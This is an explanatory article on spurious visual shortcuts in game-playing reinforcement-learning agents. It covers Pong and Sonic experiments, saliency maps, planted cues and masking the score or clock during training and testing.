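# Spurious visual shortcuts in game-playing agents, and masking the screen to remove them

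## How a game-playing network sees the screen, and what makes a feature spurious

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Video games are a standard test for it because they supply both a picture to act on and a score to learn from. The program that plays, called the agent, can reach a high score in ways its designers did not intend. For instance, it may act on something that merely accompanies success, such as the score display, a running clock or the position of the opponent's paddle. It then plays well only as long as that correlation holds. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, found that agents of several designs lost much of their score on altered Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. They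 attributed the losses to shortcuts of this kind. Most of the evidence comes from networks that learn a single game from scratch, so it supports only weak conclusions about general-purpose models.

### Learning Pong from pixels and points

In Pong, the Atari version of table tennis, the agent moves the paddle on the right of the screen, the game's code moves the opponent's paddle on the left, and the first side to reach 21 points wins. At any moment, the console's memory holds the complete situation, called the state, which includes the ball's exact position and speed. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN. Its agent receives a picture of the screen, called the observation, instead of the state. It responds with an action from a fixed list, which in Pong amounts to moving up, moving down or staying put.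 The game then returns the change in score as a reward, which is 1 when the opponent misses, −1 when the agent misses, and 0 at almost all other steps.

A policy is the trained function that turns what the agent observes into a choice of action. Learning a policy from the reward alone is hard, because a good shot may not score until many frames after the paddle hits the ball. The agent therefore usually learns a value too, which is the total future reward it can expect from a given position, with later rewards counting for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at this step and the ones after it, the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

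DQN estimates this total separately for each action, and its policy picks the action with the highest estimate, except for some random moves during training that let it try other actions. Training repeatedly compares an old estimate with a newer one, which is the reward received plus γ times the best estimate for the next observation, and adjusts the network's weights to narrow the gap. Any arrangement of pixels that helps narrow the gap can gain influence, whether or not it has anything to do with the ball.

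### What reaches the network

An Atari frame is 210 by 160 pixels, with a palette of 128 colours. Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to greyscale, reduced it to 84 by 84 pixels and gave the network the last four frames as a stack. The stack matters because a single frame of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving.

The result is 28,224 brightness values, none of them labeled "ball" or "score". The network started with no game-specific information, only the video, the reward, a signal that the game had ended and the list of possible actions. Its first layers apply the same small filters across the whole image, so they process the edge of a digit and the edge of a paddle in the same way. A human player already knows that numerals at the top of a screen show information about the game and take no part in it. The network can learn this only from the reward, which does not discourage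 reading the numerals as long as doing so does not hurt the score.

The 2013 and 2015 versions of DQN both give the network an 84-by-84 image, but only the 2015 image includes the score. The 2013 version first shrank the frame to 110 by 84 pixels, then cropped it to an 84-by-84 region that "roughly captures the playing area". The crop removed 26 of the 110 rows and was needed because the graphics-card code for the network's filters expected square images. The better-known 2015 version, from the same group, resized the whole frame to 84 by 84 without cropping it.

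In other work, too, the input size doesn't show whether the network can see the score. Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, mention that their 84-by-84 preprocessing removes the visible score in most games, though the agent still receives the reward. Shrinking the image would not remove the score, so their preprocessing presumably crops it as well.

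### Spurious features and shortcuts

A spurious feature predicts good actions in training only because of a correlation that may not hold elsewhere. A policy takes a shortcut when it relies on a spurious feature instead of what the task is meant to require. A policy may ignore many of the spurious features on the screen, so finding one does not show that the agent uses it.

Under that definition, whether a feature is spurious depends on what the task is "meant to require". The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally separates the input features that are relevant to solving the task in the intended way from the rest, and counts any correlation between the remaining features and the right answer as spurious. The water behind a bird is spurious if a classifier is meant to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their bodies, but relevant if it is meant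 to sort them by habitat. The strength of the correlation doesn't matter, so even a correlation of exactly 1 can be spurious.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when location no longer predicted the shape. It had learned where the shapes were rather than what they looked like. Either feature was enough to classify the training pictures, so testing on similar pictures could not reveal which one the network used. Training and testing an Atari agent on one unchanged game has the same limitation.

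Of the three cues in the opening paragraph, the score display is the clearest example of a spurious feature. Painting over the digits would not change the ball, the paddles or the rules, but the digits can predict the right action wherever a given score tends to come up at the same point in the game. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) named this problem "observational overfitting". An agent overfits in this way when it relies on parts of the observation that are irrelevant to the game's underlying dynamics, so that it plays worse when those parts change. In the paper's model, the screen combines two functions of the state s. One, f(s), is the same in every level and carries things like the player's figure and the monsters. The other, g_θ(s), is decoration that varies with the level θ. A policy without observational overfitting would act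 the same however the decoration changed with θ.

An accurate value estimate should still depend on the score, even though the right paddle position does not. When a player has 20 points in Pong, their next point ends the game, so there is no more reward to earn after it.

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) argues that this mismatch is a general source of overfitting. It shows two levels of a platform game, Ninja, that open with equivalent scenes, one on a black background and one on blue. The correct action in both is to move right. But a trained agent needs 24 steps to finish the black level and 50 to finish the blue one, and the reward of 10 comes only at the end. With a γ of 0.99, for example, the two openings are worth about 7.9 and 6.1. A network has to tell the levels apart to predict these values, and it can do so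 by the background colour. Policy and value commonly share most of one network, so the policy can then use the colour to choose actions too.

Later measurements fit this account. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared agents whose policy and value estimate share a network with agents that use a separate network for each. With separate networks, the policy's internal representation held 20 per cent less information about which training level was on screen, and the value network's held 35 per cent more.

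It is harder to say whether a clock on the screen is a spurious feature. Suppose an agent always runs through a level by the same route at the same pace. It then reaches the same ditch at second 12 every time, and jumping at second 12 works as well as jumping at the ditch. A delay anywhere before the ditch breaks this link. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin and Rachelson, 2022) describes the general pattern as a misleading signal that correlates with progress but does not carry over to new levels. Unlike a network trained on a fixed collection of photographs, a game-playing agent produces its own training data, so the clock looks more reliable as the agent's play becomes more regular.

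One common training protocol, which Blüml and colleagues followed, disrupts such timetables by giving the game a 25 per cent chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of the chosen one. A policy that hurries as the clock runs down is not taking a shortcut if the level ends when time runs out, because a player ought to hurry then.

The opponent's paddle in Pong matters to play because the ball bounces off it and a player scores by aiming away from it. But the game's code also moves the paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so its height is a good proxy for the ball's. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that trained agents used the opponent's height to position their own paddles, a policy that depends on the opponent continuing to track the ball.

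This case fits the definition of a shortcut, provided that "spurious" describes how a feature is used. The paddle's pixels are relevant for aiming but spurious for catching. The case does not fit the strict definition of observational overfitting, because the paddle is part of the game's dynamics. It is less clear why a network would prefer the paddle as a cue when the ball is visible. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that models tend to favour the less noisy cue. This may be part of the reason, since the ball is only a pixel or two in the shrunken image, while the paddle is still a bar.

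### Wrong goals and strange pictures

Some failures outside training do not come from a shortcut in this sense. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the system must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting.

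This failure also comes from a spurious link. The coin had always been at the end of the level, and placing it at random in just 2 per cent of training levels helped greatly. The categories therefore overlap, but they differ in how the agent plays once the link breaks. The CoinRun agent still plays competently, while a Pong agent that has lost its only guide to the ball's height misses the ball. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) would class the second case as capability misgeneralization, meaning incompetent behaviour outside the training conditions. Usage is not settled, and Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong case goal misalignment, although their agent fails to catch the ball once the opponent is hidden.

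Some agents do badly whenever the screen looks unfamiliar. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) describes an agent that reached 300 points in Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball, but scored 3 or less on versions with purely visual changes, such as added green lines. Green lines had not been correlated with anything in training, so adding them may not have broken any correlation the agent relied on.

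*KAGE-Bench* (2026), a test suite that holds the control problem fixed and varies only the picture, shows that this sensitivity is uneven. Changes to the background or lighting often caused task success to collapse, while changes to the look of the agent's own figure did comparatively little harm. Some of the background failures may well be due to shortcuts, but neither the drop in score nor the type of change is enough alone to show whether they are. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts the changes an agent can meet after training into new layouts, new goals and new appearances, and a shortcut can appear under any of these.

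### Masking in training and masking in testing

Masking means hiding part of the observation from the agent, for instance under a black rectangle. The 2013 DQN crop was in effect an unintended mask in both training and testing.

Masking the screen only during testing leaves the trained weights unchanged and tests what the network has learned. If the policy plays worse with a region hidden, that region had some influence on its actions. A saliency map, a heat map of how strongly each screen region affects the network's output, gives a similar hint without changing the game. However, it does not show what the network uses a region for. Blüml and colleagues point out that maps of Pong agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible.

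Covering a cue with a black rectangle creates an unfamiliar image, so a drop in score might reflect that unfamiliarity, as in the Breakout failure, rather than the loss of the cue. It helps to compare the result with hiding an equally large region elsewhere, or to replace the cue with something the agent has seen before, such as a different but plausible displayed score. The direction of the errors also helps identify the cause. If the agent's paddle follows the opponent's and moves away from the ball, unfamiliarity is a poor explanation.

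Masking the score digits during training changes what the network learns, because it can't learn to depend on digits that are never in its input. Song and colleagues blacked out the scoreboard of a platform game while the agent was learning. If an agent trained this way does better on unseen levels than one trained with the scoreboard visible, the digits were probably hurting performance. But this compares two different policies, and it doesn't show which parts of the screen either one relies on.

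Hiding one cue also does not guarantee that the network will use the intended one. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring model at Amazon that favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the names of women's colleges. An agent that cannot see a clock might likewise infer its progress from the scenery. Masking a cue that is part of the game also has a drawback, because an agent that never sees the opponent's paddle, for example, cannot use it to aim.

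## Cues planted on purpose: hint pixels and a frame counter

A saliency map of a trained network can look sensible and still be wrong, and nobody knows independently which pixels the network uses, so the map is hard to check. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) describes this missing ground truth as the central difficulty in explaining complex systems. Researchers can get around it by planting a cue in the game, so that they know beforehand where a shortcut could come from. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) added hint pixels at the top of the screen that showed the right move. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues, 2024) added a bar above the Pong field, and the bar grew by one pixel per frame.

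### Three ways to compute saliency

The simplest method uses gradients, which measure, for every pixel, how fast the network's output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, write this as w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s, where s is the current screen, a is the chosen action and Q(s, a) is the network's estimate of the future reward from taking it. Gradient maps take little computation but are often hard to read. Greydanus and colleagues attribute this to the method's reliance on changing thousands of pixels independently, which tends to produce a picture the game could never show.

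Iyer and colleagues remove whole objects. Their program finds an object by matching the screen against a stored picture of it, paints over it in the background colour and runs the network again. The object's saliency is Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a), where s′ is the screen without the object. A ghost in Ms. Pac-Man therefore gets a negative saliency if removing it raises the network's estimate. Somebody has to supply the list of objects, and the saliency map cannot show whether the score digits matter unless they are on that list.

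The blur method of Greydanus and colleagues needs no such list. It smudges one small region of the screen and measures how much the network's outputs move. The smudged image is

I′ = I(1 − M) + A(I)M

Here I is the current frame and A(I) is a copy of the whole frame after a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. M is a soft round spot, close to 1 at its centre and fading to 0 over a few pixels (its standard deviation is 5). The multiplication runs pixel by pixel, so the result is blurred inside the spot and sharp everywhere else. The saliency of the spot's location is

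S = ½‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

where u is the list of raw outputs, one per action, that the network then converts into probabilities. In words, S is half the sum of the squared changes in those outputs. The same formula applied to the value estimate gives a second map, of what matters for predicting reward. To save time, Greydanus and colleagues computed S only at every fifth pixel in each direction and stretched the result to full size.

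In this example with invented numbers, the spot lands on the ball in Pong. A ball pixel has brightness 1.0, the blurred copy has 0.2 there, and M is 0.75, so the new brightness is 1.0 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.4. The outputs for up, stay and down are 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 on the sharp frame and 1.0, 0.7 and −0.4 on the smudged one. The sizes of the changes are 1.0, 0.2 and 0.6, so S = ½(1.00 + 0.04 + 0.36) = 0.7. The ball counts as salient even though "up" is still the most likely move.

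Now suppose a blur somewhere else lowers all three outputs by 1. S is then ½ × 3 = 1.5, more than twice as high as before. But the probabilities of the three moves do not change, because they depend only on the differences between the outputs. So S measures how much a blur changes the network's outputs, which is not quite the same as how much it affects play.

The method has two further limits. Blurring a patch of uniform colour does not change it, so the map cannot show that the absence of something mattered. The blur also affects only the current frame. The agents in this study had a memory of earlier frames, so a region might score low because the network still had the information from those frames.

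### The hint-pixel experiment

Greydanus and colleagues planted a cue by adding a few hint pixels to the top of each frame. Each position stood for one possible action, and only the position for a strong "expert" agent's most probable action was lit. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's moves from these frames, and trained control agents the same way but with random values in the hint pixels. The researchers called the agents with genuine hints "overfit" because they could get every answer right by copying the hint.

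Training stopped after 3 million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human baselines. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the groups' blur maps differed in all three games. The overfit agents' maps highlighted the hint pixels, sometimes together with the ball, while the control agents' maps highlighted the field of play.

The control group makes this more convincing than a single map would be. A saliency method might highlight small bright marks whatever the network had learned, but both groups had such marks in the same place, so the difference in the maps must come from training. The paper does not report a test with the hints hidden or deliberately wrong. Such a test would have shown how far the overfit agents' play depended on the hints, and whether an agent whose map also lit up on the ball could have managed without them.

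To test whether the saliency maps would also help non-experts, the researchers showed 31 students at Oregon State University videos of an overfit agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without the maps and then with them. Without the maps, 15 students picked the overfit agent as having the more robust strategy, 11 picked the control agent, and 5 could not tell. With the maps, 8 picked the overfit agent, 18 picked the control agent, and 5 could not tell.

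In a second question, students had to say what visual information each agent mainly used. Of the 31 students, 21 said the overfit agent used the ball when they saw the videos without maps, and 21 said it used the hint pixels when they saw the maps. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the change could come from a second viewing, although students who switched mostly explained that the first agent was attending to "the green dots". The survey shows that people can read a map with a glaring cue in it, but subtler maps are harder. When Iyer and colleagues asked 40 people whether a set of object maps belonged to a Ms. Pac-Man clip they had just watched, 61 per cent of the answers were right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

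### A clock above the Pong field

Hüyük and colleagues added a bar to Pong that shows only the time, unlike the hint pixels, which revealed the answer directly. On frame n, the first n pixels of the top two rows are white. The researchers switched off the game's random repetition of actions and restarted the game after the first point, so every game began identically and the same moves always had the same result. An agent can then win by choosing each move based on the frame number, without using the ball's position.

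They also attached a second picture to the screen, which they called a distraction. A small network with random weights drew it from the ball's two coordinates and the heights of the two paddles, so it held the same information as the playing field in scrambled form. During training, the picture came from one of two such networks, chosen at random.

Four sets of agents learned the game, each with a different filter that stayed in place during training and testing. Each of the two tests changed one thing. In one, the game ran for 1 to 21 frames without input before the bar started counting, so the bar no longer matched the gameplay. In the other, new drawing networks produced the distractions. The table shows regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result, on a scale where 1 is the worst.

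| What the filter hid | Regret in training | Regret on new starting states | Regret with new distractions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.001 | 0.655 | 0.699 |
| The bar | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.642 |
| The bar and the distraction | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Everything except the bar | 0.023 | 0.954 | 0.023 |

The agents in the last row saw only the bar. They played almost perfectly in training, which confirms that the bar was a sufficient cue, but they failed almost completely when the start moved. Because they had no other cue to use, their failure is weak evidence of what an agent does when it can also see the ball.

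The first two rows are more informative on that point. These agents trained on the same screens, apart from the bar, and hiding it cut the regret on new starts from 0.655 to 0.001. So the agents that could see both the ball and the bar came to depend on the bar. They did less badly than the agents with only the bar, perhaps because they combined the timetable with some tracking of the ball. The scores aren't enough to confirm this, because a new start also pairs familiar bar lengths with unfamiliar ball positions, and an agent could be reacting to the odd combination instead of following the clock.

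### Recognition regret and decision regret

Hüyük and colleagues wanted to know where in the network such failures arise. They divide an agent into a recognition part ρ, the image-processing layers that turn the screen into a compact list of features, and a decision part π, the layers that turn those features into an action. If V(ρ, π) is the expected discounted reward and ρ₀ and π₀ are the parts under study, then

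recognition regret = max V(ρ, π) − max V(ρ₀, π)

decision regret = max V(ρ₀, π) − V(ρ₀, π₀)

The first maximum in the first line is over all pairs of parts. The other two maxima keep ρ₀ fixed and are over decision parts only. Recognition regret is therefore the reward that no decision part could recover, because the features lack something it needs. Decision regret is the extra reward that a better decision part would have earned from the same features. The two add up to the total regret.

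Nobody can search all possible networks, so the researchers estimated these quantities by retraining. They compared the original agent with one trained from scratch in the test version of the game, and with a hybrid that kept the original recognition part and retrained only the decision part in the test version. As a check, they made some agents act at random occasionally, which produced mostly decision regret. They also masked random pixels in trained agents' input during testing, which produced mostly recognition regret, as expected.

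Hüyük and colleagues found that, for the agents that saw the whole screen, decision regret made up 0.652 of the 0.655 regret on new starts. These agents' features still contained everything needed to play, and retraining the last layers nearly restored perfect play. The researchers call such features over-specific, meaning that they include irrelevant information that the decision part responds to. For the agents that saw only the bar, recognition regret made up 0.737 of the 0.954 regret. Their features were under-specific, since how late the game started cannot be worked out from the length of the bar.

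These labels depend on the test as much as on the network. The paper's appendix describes a three-state game in which the recognition part reads only a timestamp, much like the agents that saw only the bar. Here, though, the recognition regret is zero and the paper classes the features as over-specific. This is because the test has one new starting state instead of many, so retraining can learn a new action for each timestamp. A low recognition regret therefore does not guarantee that the features describe the game itself.

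The same paper also plants a cue in a maze where the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door. In training, the colour of the key and door indicates the door's position: red for north, green for centre, blue for south. In testing, both are always grey. Agents with an unfiltered view had a regret of 0.911 in the grey mazes, mostly decision regret, while agents that saw everything in grey during both training and testing had none. Grey was new to the first group, so unfamiliarity may explain part of their regret. The researchers then gave the unfiltered agents fewer features to work with, hoping they would drop the irrelevant ones. Decision regret fell, but recognition regret rose as the networks kept information about the colour and lost information about the door, and the agents did no better overall.

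### From planted cues to natural ones

Experiments with planted cues show that networks of this kind can take a shortcut while playing well, and that hiding the cue can prevent it, but not how often this happens in unmodified games. The hint was designed to be correct in every frame, and the bar tracked time exactly in a game without chance. A real score display or timer predicts the right move less reliably and competes with many other cues. A blur map that picks out a flawless hint in a fixed position might miss a cue that matters only occasionally.

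A network may also ignore a planted cue. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes an image classifier trained on pictures with informative objects both at the centre and near the edge. The classifier reached 100 per cent accuracy while ignoring the central objects. The paper concludes that a researcher who wants ground truth has to design the network as well as the data. Maier and colleagues go further by rebuilding the Atari console itself in a form that gradient methods can analyse. Its screens match the reference emulator pixel for pixel on 64 games. Saliency methods can then be applied to a fully known mechanism, although that mechanism is the console's rather than a trained player's.

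A cue can also cause errors when it is not on screen. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier that had learned to rely on a planted red patch mistook a sheep for a cow in a picture without the patch. A standard saliency map could not highlight a patch that was absent from the picture, and it highlighted the sheep instead. The researchers found the patch only by tracing the error back to the training images.

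Changing how a cue relates to the task can help show whether an agent relies on it. *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a grid world where the agent must pick up a ball of a given colour. A red box is placed beside the right ball, placed beside a wrong one, or left out. An attribution method suggested that a neural network relied heavily on the squares around the target, whereas a player built from decision trees gave most weight to the target itself. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Beylier, Selder and colleagues added a second ball to Pong that earned no reward. Their agents' saliency maps still showed some weight on it. When the agents could reach only one of the two balls, they mostly went for the one that counted but sometimes played the worthless one, consistent with the maps.

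### Later checks of saliency on Atari

Since 2018, researchers have tested the maps on agents without planted hints, and the results have cast some doubt on the blur method. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five methods that make maps by altering the image, using DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and redrew the map each time. A faithful map should change as soon as the output layer is randomized, because that layer has the most direct effect on the action. The blur maps changed relatively little.

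The formula for S caused the problem because it adds up the changes in every output, as in the invented example where all three outputs fell together. Scoring only the chosen action largely fixed the problem, but painting the spot black instead of blurring it did not.

In another test, Huber and colleagues covered the whole screen and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, starting with those that the map ranked highest. If the ranking is right, the network's output for its original action should recover quickly. They tested 1,000 screens per game, and no method did consistently well. When the cover was random noise, randomly generated maps beat all five methods in Frostbite and Space Invaders at finding the pixels that made the chosen action look better than the others.

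Four of the five methods also regularly highlighted the score display. The exception was SARFA, which is designed to isolate what is specific to the chosen action. None of the SARFA maps that the researchers inspected marked the score. A highlighted score may therefore reflect the value estimate, which ought to depend on the score, and have little to do with the choice of move. A later section covers the broader argument in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* against treating saliency maps as explanations.

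Beylier and colleagues checked their saliency maps by recolouring parts of the screen. In Breakout, about 60 per cent of the saliency of DQN and a related algorithm, QR-DQN, fell on the bricks, against about 20 per cent for A2C and PPO, two algorithms that learn a policy directly. Recolouring the bricks during testing removed nearly all of DQN's and QR-DQN's reward but did not harm A2C or PPO. Recolouring the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the four. This supports using the maps to identify which objects a policy is sensitive to. It does not rule out a score shortcut, because the recoloured digits still show the same number.

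Beylier and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with four saliency methods, including gradients and blurring, and found the same broad pattern but different amounts of saliency. In their version of Pong, the gradient and blur methods put more than 60 per cent of the saliency on the empty background. Both also gave more weight to the agent's displayed score than layer-wise relevance propagation did, a method that divides the output among the neurons of each layer in turn, back to the pixels. The researchers suspect spillover, because a map with soft edges can assign the paddle's saliency to the score when the agent's paddle is near the top wall.

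## Sonic the Hedgehog: steering by the scoreboard and the clock

*Sonic the Hedgehog*, a series of platform games in which the player mostly runs to the right, shows a clock at the top left of the screen. Unlike the artificial clock that Hüyük and colleagues drew as a bar above the Pong field, this one is part of the game. Song and colleagues used Sonic as their main example of observational overfitting, and their study is an early test of whether hiding a natural cue during training helps an agent on levels it has never seen.

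### The scoreboard experiment

*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) splits 58 levels from three Sonic games into 47 for training and 11 for testing. The test levels come from zones that also supply training levels, so the objects and textures are mostly familiar but the layouts are new. An agent earns reward for moving right, up to a total of 9,000 at the end of the level, plus a bonus of up to 1,000 for getting there quickly. An attempt ends when the agent finishes the level, loses a life or has played for 4,500 steps, about five minutes.

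Song and colleagues trained agents on the 47 levels until they earned a reward of 5,000, then tested them on the other 11 without further training. Saliency maps made with the blur method highlighted the timer, clouds and background textures. The clouds and textures move backward across the screen as Sonic moves forward, so they also track progress through the level.

A highlighted timer may only reflect the network's estimate of future reward, so the researchers ran two further experiments. In the first, they showed an agent only the scoreboard, and it still reached 5,000 in training. In the second, they trained two networks with a black rectangle covering the scoreboard. One was NatureCNN, the small image network associated with DQN, and the other was IMPALA, a deeper network with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output.

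| Network | Test reward, scoreboard visible | Test reward, scoreboard blacked out | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NatureCNN | 1,052 | 1,141 | 89 (8.5%) |
| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 | 120 (10.6%) |

The standard deviation between runs was 40.

### How much the gain shows

The gain is probably real, partly because both networks improved, but the paper does not give the number of runs. With one run per condition, chance would produce differences with a standard deviation of about 57, so gains of 89 and 120 would be unremarkable. With five runs per condition, the standard deviation would fall to about 25 and the gains would look reliable.

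The gain is also small. With the scoreboard visible, IMPALA's test reward was 3,870 below its training reward of 5,000. Hiding the scoreboard reduced that gap to 3,750, or by about 3 per cent. This figure is rough because the researchers divided the test levels into several starting positions, and an attempt that starts partway through a level has less reward left to earn. Still, the human players whom Nichol and colleagues recruited averaged 7,438 on the test levels, with an hour of play on each. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that agents struggled to generalize from Sonic's few training levels and that progress on the benchmark was hard to measure.

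Masking may have helped so little because the agents that could see the scoreboard depended on it only slightly, or because the masked agents switched to other cues, such as the clouds, which the rectangle left in place. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also has no control with an equally large rectangle elsewhere, so part of the gain could come from giving the network less to memorize. The researchers mention the rectangle only "during training", but presumably they kept it in testing too, since otherwise the masked agents would have met digits they had never seen. They report only the reward, so we don't know whether the masked agents played differently, for instance by timing their jumps to the obstacles instead of the clock.

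In an earlier workshop version of their paper, Song and colleagues attribute the scoreboard-only result to the timer alone. But the timer starts from the same reading in every level, so an agent that saw only the time would have to choose its buttons in the same way at second 12 of all 47 levels. It is not obvious how one schedule could average 5,000, close to the 5,084 that Nichol and colleagues' agent, trained with PPO on the whole screen, scored on the same levels. The score digits may have helped the agent tell levels apart, since they depend on what the player has done so far. Song and colleagues may also have trained this agent on fewer levels.

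Nichol and colleagues wrote a simple program called JERK that plays Sonic using the reward but ignoring the screen. It runs right, jumps at random, backs up when it stops making progress, and increasingly replays the button sequences that earned the most. Over a million steps of practice on each test level, its attempts averaged 1,904, against 1,489 for PPO, which does see the screen. These averages include the early attempts, and both programs were scoring higher by the end. The benchmark adds a little randomness to discourage such scripts. Each new action has a 25 per cent chance of starting one frame, or a sixtieth of a second, late.

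### Why many policies fit the same levels

Real Sonic levels differ in both layout and scenery. To study the scenery alone, Song and colleagues built a model in which every level has the same states, actions, rewards and rules, and only the picture changes:

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here φ_θ(s) is the observation in level θ when the underlying state is s. As before, f(s) is the shared part and g_θ(s) is the decoration. The function h combines them, for example by drawing the characters over a background. The generalization gap is the average reward on the training levels minus the expected reward over all possible levels. A policy that doesn't depend on g_θ(s) earns the same reward in every level, so its gap is zero.

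Because g_θ(s) also depends on the state, it can carry enough information in a training level to choose the right action. The reward alone then does not favor a policy that uses f(s).

A simplified version with two inputs makes this concrete. Let the state s be a single number, such as the distance from a target, and let the right action be −s, which cancels it. The agent observes the pair (s, ws), where w depends on the level and equals 1 in training. A linear policy multiplies the first input by a weight a and the second by a weight b, so its action is

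as + bws = (a + bw)s

In training, where w = 1, every pair of weights with a + b = −1 works perfectly. The pair (−1, 0) uses only the first input, (0, −1) uses only the second, and the infinitely many others use both, but only (−1, 0) works for every w.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. If s² averages 1, the error is ½(a + b + 1)², and its slope is a + b + 1 for both weights, so they change by the same amount at each step. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.25, each weight goes to −0.25, then −0.375, then −0.4375, and approaches −0.5. At (−0.5, −0.5), the training error is zero. But in a new level with w = −1, the action is −0.5s + 0.5s = 0, so the agent does nothing.

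Masking the second input in training sets it to zero, so b never affects the error and only a can reduce it. Gradient descent then takes a to −1, and the policy is right for every w. If we mask the second input only in testing, the weights are still (−0.5, −0.5), so the action is −0.5s in every level and the agent makes half the correction it should. Masking in testing can therefore show that a policy depends on a cue without giving us a policy that plays well.

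The result also depends on the starting weights. Because a and b always change by the same amount, the difference between them stays constant. Training that starts at (0.6, 0) ends at (−0.2, −0.8), which relies on the spurious input even more. Song and colleagues prove more generally that, in a one-step control problem, gradient descent cannot remove the part of the random starting weights that the training levels leave unconstrained.

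Training on more varied levels helps. If training also includes a level with w = −1, the weights must satisfy a − b = −1 as well as a + b = −1, and only (−1, 0) satisfies both. The researchers' version has many more inputs, and each level's decoration points in a new direction, so no finite number of levels fully corrects the weights. Starting from zero, training on m levels gives the shared part m/(m + 1) of its correct weight, which is half for one level, as in the example, and ten elevenths for ten.

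In this example, the second input is harmless in training but no better than the first, though it can be useful when the data is noisy. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off for regression models, in which relying on a spurious feature can reduce error on new data of the same kind as the training data. An agent tested only on familiar levels could then look better because of its shortcut.

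### Input size and network architecture

To see what affects the size of the gap, Song and colleagues turned to the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the objective is quadratic. Their usual setting gave the policy 100 useful numbers and 1,000 decorative ones. The gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of decorative inputs, so quadrupling them about doubled it. Their one-step theory does not predict this growth. They suggest that the many-step problem's more complicated error surface leads gradient descent to worse solutions.

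Adding layers to the policy reduced the gap, and so did making the layers wider. A stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can, so the benefit must come from how the extra layers change training, an effect known as implicit regularization. An explicit penalty on large weights, especially in the first layer, also worked. But in these artificial tasks the decoration always arrives through the same inputs, so such a penalty can act almost like a mask.

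The researchers then tested image networks on simulated control tasks, converting the numerical state into an 84-by-84 picture, half of it produced by f and half by g_θ. NatureCNN generalized worst, IMPALA did better, and a larger version, IMPALA-LARGE, did best. The three networks rank in the same order on CoinRun, the platform game with a coin at the end of each level. The artificial pictures don't resemble a game, so the ranking cannot depend only on how well a network suits game graphics.

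The larger networks were worse at memorizing the decoration. When the researchers showed the networks only the g_θ half, which forces them to memorize each level separately, NatureCNN (about 600,000 parameters) could learn 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA (622,000) could learn 2 but not 5, and IMPALA-LARGE (823,000) could not learn even 2.

The Sonic results only partly fit this. With the scoreboard visible, replacing NatureCNN with IMPALA raised the test reward by 78, nearly as much as the 89 NatureCNN gained from masking. But if IMPALA's resistance to memorizing decoration had kept it from relying on the timer, masking should have helped it less than it helped NatureCNN. IMPALA gained 120 from masking, although the difference of 31 could easily be noise. The timer may be too easy to read for the choice between these networks to matter.

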